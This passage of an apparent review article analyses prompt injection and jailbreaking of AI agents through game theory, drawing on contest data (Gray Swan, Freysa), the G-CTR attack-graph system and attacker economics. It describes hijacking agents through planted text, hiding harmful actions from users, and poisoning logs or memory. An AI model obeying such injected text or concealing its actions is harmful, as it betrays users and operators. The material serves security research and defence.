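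The example's success rate of 25.4% is the probability that the sender's model writes one particular email (0.94) multiplied by the probability that the receiver clicks on it (0.27). Zhu assumed both numbers and reports no experiment with either model. The receiver's payoffs have no numerical values, so readers can't check that its prompt is a best response. The calculation also counts the other 6% of emails as failures. If the receiver clicked on all of those, the rate would be 31.4%. The paper therefore defines a kind of game and its solutions, but it doesn't demonstrate that language models reach them.

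### What a message can change

In a classical signalling game, the receiver treats a message as evidence. Players hold beliefs about each other's hidden characteristics and use Bayes' rule to update them from what they observe, as Zhu describes in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*. The receiver then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. A message can change the receiver's beliefs but not the receiver's payoffs or the rule that turns beliefs into actions.

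Suppose one email in ten is malicious. Acting on a genuine email is worth 1 to the receiver, acting on a malicious one costs 10, and ignoring an email is worth 0. The receiver should act only if the probability of malice is below 1/11, or about 9%. Official-looking formatting appears in 80% of genuine emails and in a share *r* of malicious ones. When the receiver sees this formatting, the probability of malice is

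0.1*r* / (0.1*r* + 0.72).

If 40% of malicious emails have the formatting (*r* = 40%), an email with it has a 5.3% probability of being malicious, and the receiver acts on it. If all malicious emails have the formatting, the probability is 12.2% and the receiver ignores the email. The receiver switches from acting to ignoring at *r* = 72%. A receiver that knows how often attackers imitate genuine emails has an average payoff of at least 0, because it can ignore every email.

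An LLM receiver does not have this protection. In Zhu's notation, *m* helps determine the prompt *y* and then enters the model with *y*. Zhu mentions jailbreaking but not prompt injection, so what follows is an inference from the notation. A message can change the receiver's decision rule in two ways. It might lead the receiver to write a prompt that asks about the deadline but not about who sent the email. Or the prompt might be sound, but the model might follow an instruction in the email instead of the prompt.

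Suppose every malicious email carries a payload, and half of the payloads make the receiver act as soon as it reads them. The receiver then loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 per email from these payloads alone, even if its policy is to ignore every email, because it has to read an email before ignoring it.

The equilibrium definitions cover only part of this problem. If a payload works whatever the prompt, the receiver may still have chosen its best available prompt, and the loss is part of the equilibrium. But the definitions assume that the receiver maximises its own payoff after every message, and it no longer does so if the payload influences its choice of prompt.

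A receiver can prevent that second kind of influence by fixing *y* before it reads *m*. CaMeL similarly derives an agent's steps from the user's request alone. The message still reaches the model that chooses the action, so the receiver also needs limits on which actions it can take.

### How models play games with known solutions

The theory can predict behaviour only if models respond to payoffs roughly as it assumes. Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), using two simple games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. They report results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B, although their methods section lists a Gemini model instead of Claude. They described each agent as cooperative or selfish in the prompts and ran each setting ten times.

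In the one-shot zero-sum game, agent 1 wins if both agents make the same choice, and agent 2 wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability, so each is equally likely to win. The models had no such consistent strategy. Two cooperative agents tended to choose differently, so agent 1 tended to lose. With two cooperative GPT-4o agents, results hardly varied in French but looked random in English. Ten fair coin tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so chance could explain many of the lopsided averages, but nearly constant results are much harder to explain by chance.

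The other game was a prisoner's dilemma over ten rounds. Each agent gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets no penalty and the other gets 10. In theory, both agents should defect in every round when they know which round is last, and the models did mostly defect. But penalties were lower in English and when the agents didn't know the number of rounds. Two cooperative Claude agents had the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other languages. Two selfish Mistral agents did better than two cooperative ones.

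GPT-4o's results differed most between languages in the zero-sum game and least in the prisoner's dilemma. A model's stability in one game is therefore a poor predictor of its stability in another. Proverbio and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they didn't test them on a real network.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, used a signalling game closer to the spearphishing example. Each player draws a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which claims to challenge. Catching a bluff earns 4, and a false accusation loses 2. In the equilibrium they computed, players bluff when they draw a 1 or a 2 and are otherwise honest. Any claim of 3 or more is then a bluff one third of the time, so a challenge has an expected payoff of 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0.

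The equilibrium player bluffs two thirds of the time when it draws 3 or less. The models' bluff rates ranged from 11% to 73%. Wherever the data allowed a test, models departed from the equilibrium's rule about which numbers to bluff on. A model's own earlier bluff rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that changing how the prompt framed the game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate from 8% to 65–67% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. They chose these framings themselves, but the result suggests that an attacker who can add text to a prompt could change some models' strategies without changing the payoffs. The first version of their paper used the wrong equilibrium and counted empty answers as moves. The paper now corrects both errors, which show how easily a test of strategic reasoning can measure faults in the test software instead.

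Newer models do much better. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that generates new two-player card games with betting, so that models can't have memorised the solutions. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average result, at 0.72 chips per game, though its lead over the next three models was too small to be certain. Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.6 chips on the eight hardest games, compared with 3.3 overall.

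The researchers computed exact equilibria for 27 games. The leading models broke even against the equilibrium player, and weaker ones lost to it.

However, a player can break even against an equilibrium opponent and still be easy to exploit. In the audit game, a defender who never audits loses 1 per document against the equilibrium attacker, the same as the equilibrium defender. An attacker who notices the missing audits will inject into every document, raising the loss to 10 per document. Shadarevian and colleagues found that a model gained about 0.7 chips per game by learning the strategy of a fixed opponent. An attacker who probes a deployed agent has a chance to learn its habits, but opponents in their main matches had little chance to do so, because each match lasted one deal and the models kept no memory between deals.

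### Computing the equilibrium outside the model

A language model can also leave the equilibrium to ordinary software. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues built such a system, Generative Cut-the-Rope (G-CTR), and describe it in *Cybersecurity AI: A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense* (2026). (The 2025 study of injection against security agents has the same main title.) Seven of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent framework and the language model used in the experiments. G-CTR works in a loop:

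1. A security agent works on a system and records its tool calls and their outputs in a log.
2. A language model reads the log and draws an attack graph of 4 to 25 nodes. The links show how an intruder could get from one node to the next.
3. Software removes loops and dead ends. It scores the links by the messages, tokens and money that the agent needed to reach the next weakness.
4. A solver computes the equilibrium of a zero-sum game on the graph.
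5. The system summarises the solution in a digest and adds it to the agent's system prompt.

The loop repeats about every 80 tool calls. In the Cut-the-Rope game, an attacker is already somewhere on a path to the target and moves forward by two links on average between inspections. The defender chooses at random which node to inspect. The solution specifies how often to inspect each node and which paths the attacker is likely to take. In one example, the defender makes 67% of its inspections at one node and 33% at another, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 3.5%. The accuracy of that figure depends on the link scores, which measure the agent's effort rather than the probability that an attack works.

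In five exercises, the graphs contained 70% to 90% of the key nodes that human experts identified. The main experiment tested the digest in 44 attacks on one practice machine with a well-known flaw from 2014. The agent succeeded in 2 of 15 runs without a digest, 3 of 15 with a digest written from a fixed template, and 6 of 14 with a digest written by a language model. The paper's headline increase, from 20.0% to 42.9%, is between the two digests. The increase from no digest to the model-written one is larger, but the samples are so small that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

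Both digests used the same method to compute the equilibrium, so the difference between them came mostly from how they presented it. The template digest, which reported the solution most directly, added one success. The researchers didn't test a digest that a language model wrote from the log without game theory, so regular summaries might have helped just as much.

They also ran contests in which each team attacked the other's system and defended its own. The table shows results against a team with no guidance. The remaining matches were ties.

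| Who received a digest | "Cowsay" challenge: won / lost | "Pingpong" challenge: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33% / 43% | 19% / 24% |
| Defender only | 57% / 29% | 25% / 15% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 53% / 24% | 14% / 32% |
| Both, with one shared graph | 38% / 33% | 52% / 29% |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend the shared graph, which won more often than it lost in both challenges, but guiding only the defender also did so. They report 25 matches per pairing, though the percentages fit totals of between 17 and 22. With so few matches, the differences between the rows may be due to chance. The researchers suspect that guided attackers did badly because the attackers kept following paths named in the system prompt after those paths had stopped working.

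### If an opponent can write to the log

That explanation is worrying if the opponent can influence the digest. When G-CTR guides a defender, an attacker may be able to leave text in the services that the defender's agent examines. When G-CTR guides an attacker, the target's owner controls the replies that the agent records, as in Mantis. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues leave tests of adversarial robustness to future work, so these risks are inferences from the design.

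An opponent could distort the graph without giving any instructions. Because the score counts tokens, long outputs along a path would make that path look harder. Invented weaknesses could fill the limited number of nodes and crowd out real weaknesses.

A simplified game with invented numbers shows how much damage a distorted log can do. An attacker can take path A or path B, and the defender can inspect one of them. An inspected attack always fails, and an uninspected one succeeds 60% of the time. The defender should inspect each path half the time, which limits the attacker's success rate to 30%. Suppose a distorted log makes the success rate of uninspected attacks on path B look like 10% instead of 60%. From that figure, the solver correctly calculates that the defender should inspect path A 86% of the time and that no attack will succeed more than 8.6% of the time. But an attack on path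 B will actually succeed 51% of the time.

An instruction in a server's reply could also pass through the log and the graph into the digest. The digest is part of the system prompt, which agents treat as trusted. A fixed template leaves less room for this than a digest written by a language model, but the node names still come from the log. Moving the digest out of the system prompt would give injected text less authority. It would also make the guidance less effective, since Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues got worse results when they put the digest elsewhere in the context.

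The first step of this attack is realistic because G-CTR runs on CAI, the framework that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning hijacked in the 2025 *Cybersecurity AI* study through text returned by web servers. CAI already labelled such text as data, but the agent took the label to mean the content was trustworthy. The researchers then added four layers of defence and report that no attack succeeded afterwards. However, other defences with similar results against known attacks have failed against adaptive ones, and nobody appears to have tested whether a payload can get through G-CTR's graph and digest.

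### The same approach to jailbreaking

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) also describes a defender that works out its opponent's moves in advance. This defender, the Purple Agent, simulates follow-up prompts that a jailbreaker might try. It stores the ones that work, along with prompts that have already succeeded in the real conversation, and blocks any new prompt whose meaning is very close to a stored one.

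Han and Zhu tested the Purple Agent on DeepSeek-V3 against an automated attacker that concentrated on promising lines of attack. Over 200 rounds, the average number of successful jailbreaks fell from 79.0 to 39.4, so about one round in five still produced one. The defender's payoff is −1 for a jailbreak and 0 for any other outcome, so refusing every request would be optimal. Han and Zhu don't report how often the Purple Agent blocks harmless prompts.

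Their equilibrium condition is also weaker than low exploitability. It requires that prompts near the current one have a low average success rate, whereas exploitability depends on the best deviation. If one nearby prompt in fifty always works and the rest always fail, the average is 2%, but an attacker who finds the working prompt succeeds every time.

The Purple Agent's memory is open to the same kind of manipulation as G-CTR's log. If users share the memory, an attacker could look for a jailbreak worded almost like a common harmless request. After storing the jailbreak, the agent would refuse the harmless request too.

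## Public contests that measure attackers against real agents

Many of the success rates and payoffs in these games are assumptions, and others come from a single automated attacker. Public contests provide figures from hundreds of human attackers. The organisers connect commercial models to simulated tools, invite anyone to hijack the models, and pay for successes. Each contest is also a game in which the participants are the attackers, the prizes are their payoffs, and the defenders are models that don't change during play. Nasr and colleagues used a similar online competition to test published defences, whereas the contests described here compare models.

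### The rules of the 2026 competition

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a three-week competition held by the security company Gray Swan, with 464 participants, 13 models and a $40,000 prize pool. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 gave the agent tools for work such as shopping or healthcare, 15 involved coding, and 8 had the agent operate a computer through screenshots.

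Each scenario pauses a conversation just as the agent receives outside content, such as an email, and the participant writes part of that content. The agent then has one turn, which can include several tool calls. Participants see the conversation so far and know which action they need the agent to take. There is no penalty for failed attempts, so participants can keep trying.

In most scenarios, the attack has to pass two checks. A program tests whether the agent took the harmful action. A language model then scores the agent's final reply, which must not reveal the injection or the action to the user. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker must get the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The second check is based on the assumption that users read only the reply. Agents also keep a log of their tool calls,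 but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

### How often the attacks worked

Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers excluded four trial scenarios from these results. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

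Many attacks that caused the harmful action failed to hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the second check in only about 53% of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5 the share was 24%, which, given its headline rate, implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery succeeds at about twice the headline rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about four times the headline rate against Claude Opus 4.5. Noticing the attack afterwards is little help to a user whose agent has already sent the money.

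Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses should therefore develop the payload against the most resistant one available. These results also weaken the case for slowing an outbreak by running different models at neighbouring nodes, because the strongest payloads work on most of them.

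One participant wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so near-copies like these count separately. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that in security testing generally, too, a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated.

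### The 2025 challenge

Gray Swan ran an earlier contest in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants could attack the agent directly, by chatting with it, or indirectly. They didn't have to hide the result.

| | 2025 challenge | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
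| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in 2025, and 3.2% in 2026. Zou and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 12.7% (5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones), but they divide successes by user sessions, and a session can probably contain several attempts. Their 27.1% therefore can't be compared with the 2026 rates.

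Every model in the 2025 challenge failed in every scenario, whereas a year later Claude Opus 4.5 resisted all attacks in 24 of 37 scenarios. Part of that difference is due to effort, since the 2025 participants made about 1,900 attempts per model and scenario on average, compared with about 320 per scenario against Claude Opus 4.5. Still, models have improved. Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the 2025 attacks into a benchmark, and most models failed in nearly every scenario within about ten attempts. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on this benchmark because several generations of Claude had scored at or near the maximum.

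### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

At the lowest success rate in the 2026 competition, 0.5%, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and the chance would pass 50% after 139 attempts. At the highest rate, 8.5%, the chance would be over 99.9% in 100 attempts and would pass 50% after eight.

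Real attack attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* gives results for three different numbers of attempts on another Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The other measurements below come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. None of the models had extra safeguards beyond those in place at the public access point for GPT-5.6 Sol or in The Decoder's test.

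| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Chance of success if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
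| Claude Opus 5, browsing | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 9% |

The measured figure is lower in every row because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5 is an extreme case. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, so the rate there was about 7.5%. If the rate had been 0.54% in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

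An average success rate therefore overstates the danger to a typical scenario and understates it for a weak one. Attackers who can find the weak scenario have more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

Learning has the opposite effect. In the 2026 competition, when researchers reran a successful attack on a Claude or GPT model, it worked again at least half the time. The first success against Claude Opus 4.5 might take hundreds of attempts, but the next could take two. CoER's trained attackers showed a similar effect. Eight attempts succeeded more than twice as often as the first attempt's success rate would imply if attempts were independent.

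Attackers can also learn from each reply. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of direct attacks on 15 models. Letting the attacker adapt over a conversation raised the success rate from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few per cent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it for Amazon's three Nova models. Cisco, which ran the tests, sells security products. An attacker who instead plants a payload in a document usually gets no reply to learn from.

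### Rates for current models

Anthropic describes a newer benchmark that builds on the 2026 competition. Gray Swan, working with several developers and with government AI institutes in the UK and the US, had participants look for attacks in 28 new scenarios. The benchmark uses attacks that worked on many models. The table combines results that Anthropic published in July 2026 with results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last column gives ASR per attempt in OpenAI's internal tests, which used attacks from GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the GPT-5.6 figures from those tests.

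| Model | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's tests, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 0.21% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 3.77% |
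| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – | 2.94% |

Claude Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% come from different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model with a result on both, and it did worse on the larger set, so Claude Opus 5 might do worse on that set too. Safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public access points, which may have had some safeguards. Gray Swan tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on.

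OpenAI's tests rank the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order to Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses attacks written by people. Luna was the hardest to attack in OpenAI's tests and the easiest on the benchmark. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so its tests may partly measure resistance to a familiar attacker.

The Gray Swan attacks are also fixed. Anthropic used adaptive attackers in other tests, but the one in its coding test had learned on earlier models before it attacked Claude Opus 5. That attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.8, released earlier in 2026, it succeeded in 7.03% of attempts, so even the previous model's rate can differ from the current model's by a factor of more than ten.

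In the browsing test, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, they never succeeded against Claude Opus 5. If the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, this result would be compatible with attackers breaking up to 2.3% of real scenarios within ten attempts. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat two safeguards independently, one that inspects incoming text and one that checks outgoing actions. The published browsing results give only the combined figure, so readers can't tell from them whether the two fail independently.

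### Why a contest rate is not a field rate

Most real attackers know less than the contestants did. They can't see the user's conversation, and they may not know which tools the agent has. The organisers of the 2026 competition also asked developers to switch off filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates they measured an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn.

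That bound applies only to attackers like the participants. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of the contest, while people had succeeded in only a small share of them. A determined criminal might also gain much more from a company's payment system than the contest's $40,000 prize pool, and so could put in more effort than the participants did.

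The average also depends on who took part. It includes beginners' attempts and rough drafts, while a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. The ASR for a single model also varies with the selection of attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0.5% in the contest, 2.5% against the 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, and 4.7% in a single attempt on the benchmark The Decoder describes.

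In the 2026 competition, the attack success rate also varied by scenario type, from 4.8% for tool use to 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real agents, and Dziemian and colleagues think this realism may explain the lower rate. If so, the simulated scenarios make agents look more vulnerable than they are.

Above all, contest rates assume that someone is attacking. Like CoER's game, a contest can't measure how often anyone would choose to attack.

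### Freysa and the price of an attempt

Attempts in these contests were free, but Freysa, a game launched on 22 November 2024, charged for each one. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, describes an agent with a tool for paying out a prize pool. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message, and the price rose over time. The first person to get the agent to transfer the money won all of it. Someone won about $45,000 after 195 people had sent 482 messages, by which point a message cost $444.36. The winning message misled the agent about what its payment tool did.

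An attempt at price *c* for a prize *V* pays on average if its chance of success *s* satisfies

*s* > *c*/*V*.

The last message cost $444.36 to send and the prize was $45,000, so an attacker needed about a 1% chance of success to break even. Only one of the 482 messages succeeded, a rate of about 0.2%, which gives a message an expected value of about $93. The final price was therefore high enough to deter an attacker with average chances, but not one with an idea that had a better than 1% chance of working.

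The price may have discouraged careless attempts more than careful ones. Freysa's prompt and source code were public, so a participant could presumably practise on a copy for little more than the cost of running the model, and pay the full price only for a promising message. Waiting was risky because the price kept rising and another participant might win first.

### When the attacker doesn't pay

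Freysa could charge for attempts because the attacker was also the user. In indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives as an ordinary email, review or CV, so an operator who charged for each submission would also charge honest senders.

With such a charge of *c* per document in the audit game, an attacker who injects earns 4 − 6*p* − *c* on average, where *p* is the audit rate. The rate needed to deter the attacker is therefore (4 − *c*)/6. A charge of 1 lowers that rate from 2/3 to 1/2. A recruiter could then audit fewer CVs, but every applicant would have to pay, and some good ones would go elsewhere.

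Prompt injection can be profitable even when it rarely succeeds. If a successful attack is worth $10,000, each attempt is worth $850 on average at a success rate of 8.5%, and $20 at 0.2%. An email costs a fraction of a cent to send, so the attack is profitable even at the lower rate unless being caught has consequences.

Charging per document has even less effect on a payload in a public web page. The attacker pays once to publish it, and Anthropic notes that a single payload can compromise any agent that reads the page. If agents read it 10,000 times and the success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of successes is 20. The actual number could be zero or several thousand, because copies of the same model tend to respond to a given payload in the same way.

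Operators can make some repeated attempts harder without charging everyone. For example, they can limit how many messages from an unknown sender enter the agent's context, or block an account after detecting an injection. A blocked attacker then needs a new account to try again. This works for email or a marketplace with verified sellers, but not for the open web.

### Which parameters now have measurements

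An attempt at indirect injection pays the attacker on average if

*sG* > *c* + *wL*,

where *G* is the gain from success, *w* is the chance that someone traces the attempt to the attacker, and *L* is the attacker's loss if that happens.

The success rate *s* is by far the best measured, with figures for many models and kinds of work, but anyone using these figures has to check who attacked and how many attempts they had. For a game like ANSG, separate rates for each scenario are more useful than averages, because each host in the game could have its own rate.

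Some results partly measure detection. The 2026 competition estimated how often a compromised agent's reply gives the user a clue to the compromise. Anthropic's coding test measured the effect of having software inspect each tool output before Claude Opus 5 acts on it. This safeguard lowered the ASR from 0.56% to 0.18%, stopping about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. These results don't include the safeguard's false-alarm rate, which ANSG's audits would also need. They also don't measure *w*, since a defender can block an injection without learning who sent it. Anthropic says that repeated attempts make detection more likely, but doesn't quantify the effect.

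Only rough proxies exist for the attacker's costs. The prize pools came to about $2.80 per successful attack in 2025 and $4.60 in 2026. Participants may have accepted so little because they enjoyed the work or wanted recognition, and their attacks were legal, so *L* was zero. For a criminal, *L* might range from a deleted account to a prison sentence.

The contests counted each success equally, whether the agent hid an email or transferred money, so they didn't measure damage. OpenAI did test GPT-Red on a working vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. These losses were real but small, and they came from a single machine. In Freysa, the prize fixed both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss at about $45,000. That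 makes Freysa nearly zero-sum, unlike attacks on most of the deployed agents that these games are meant to represent.
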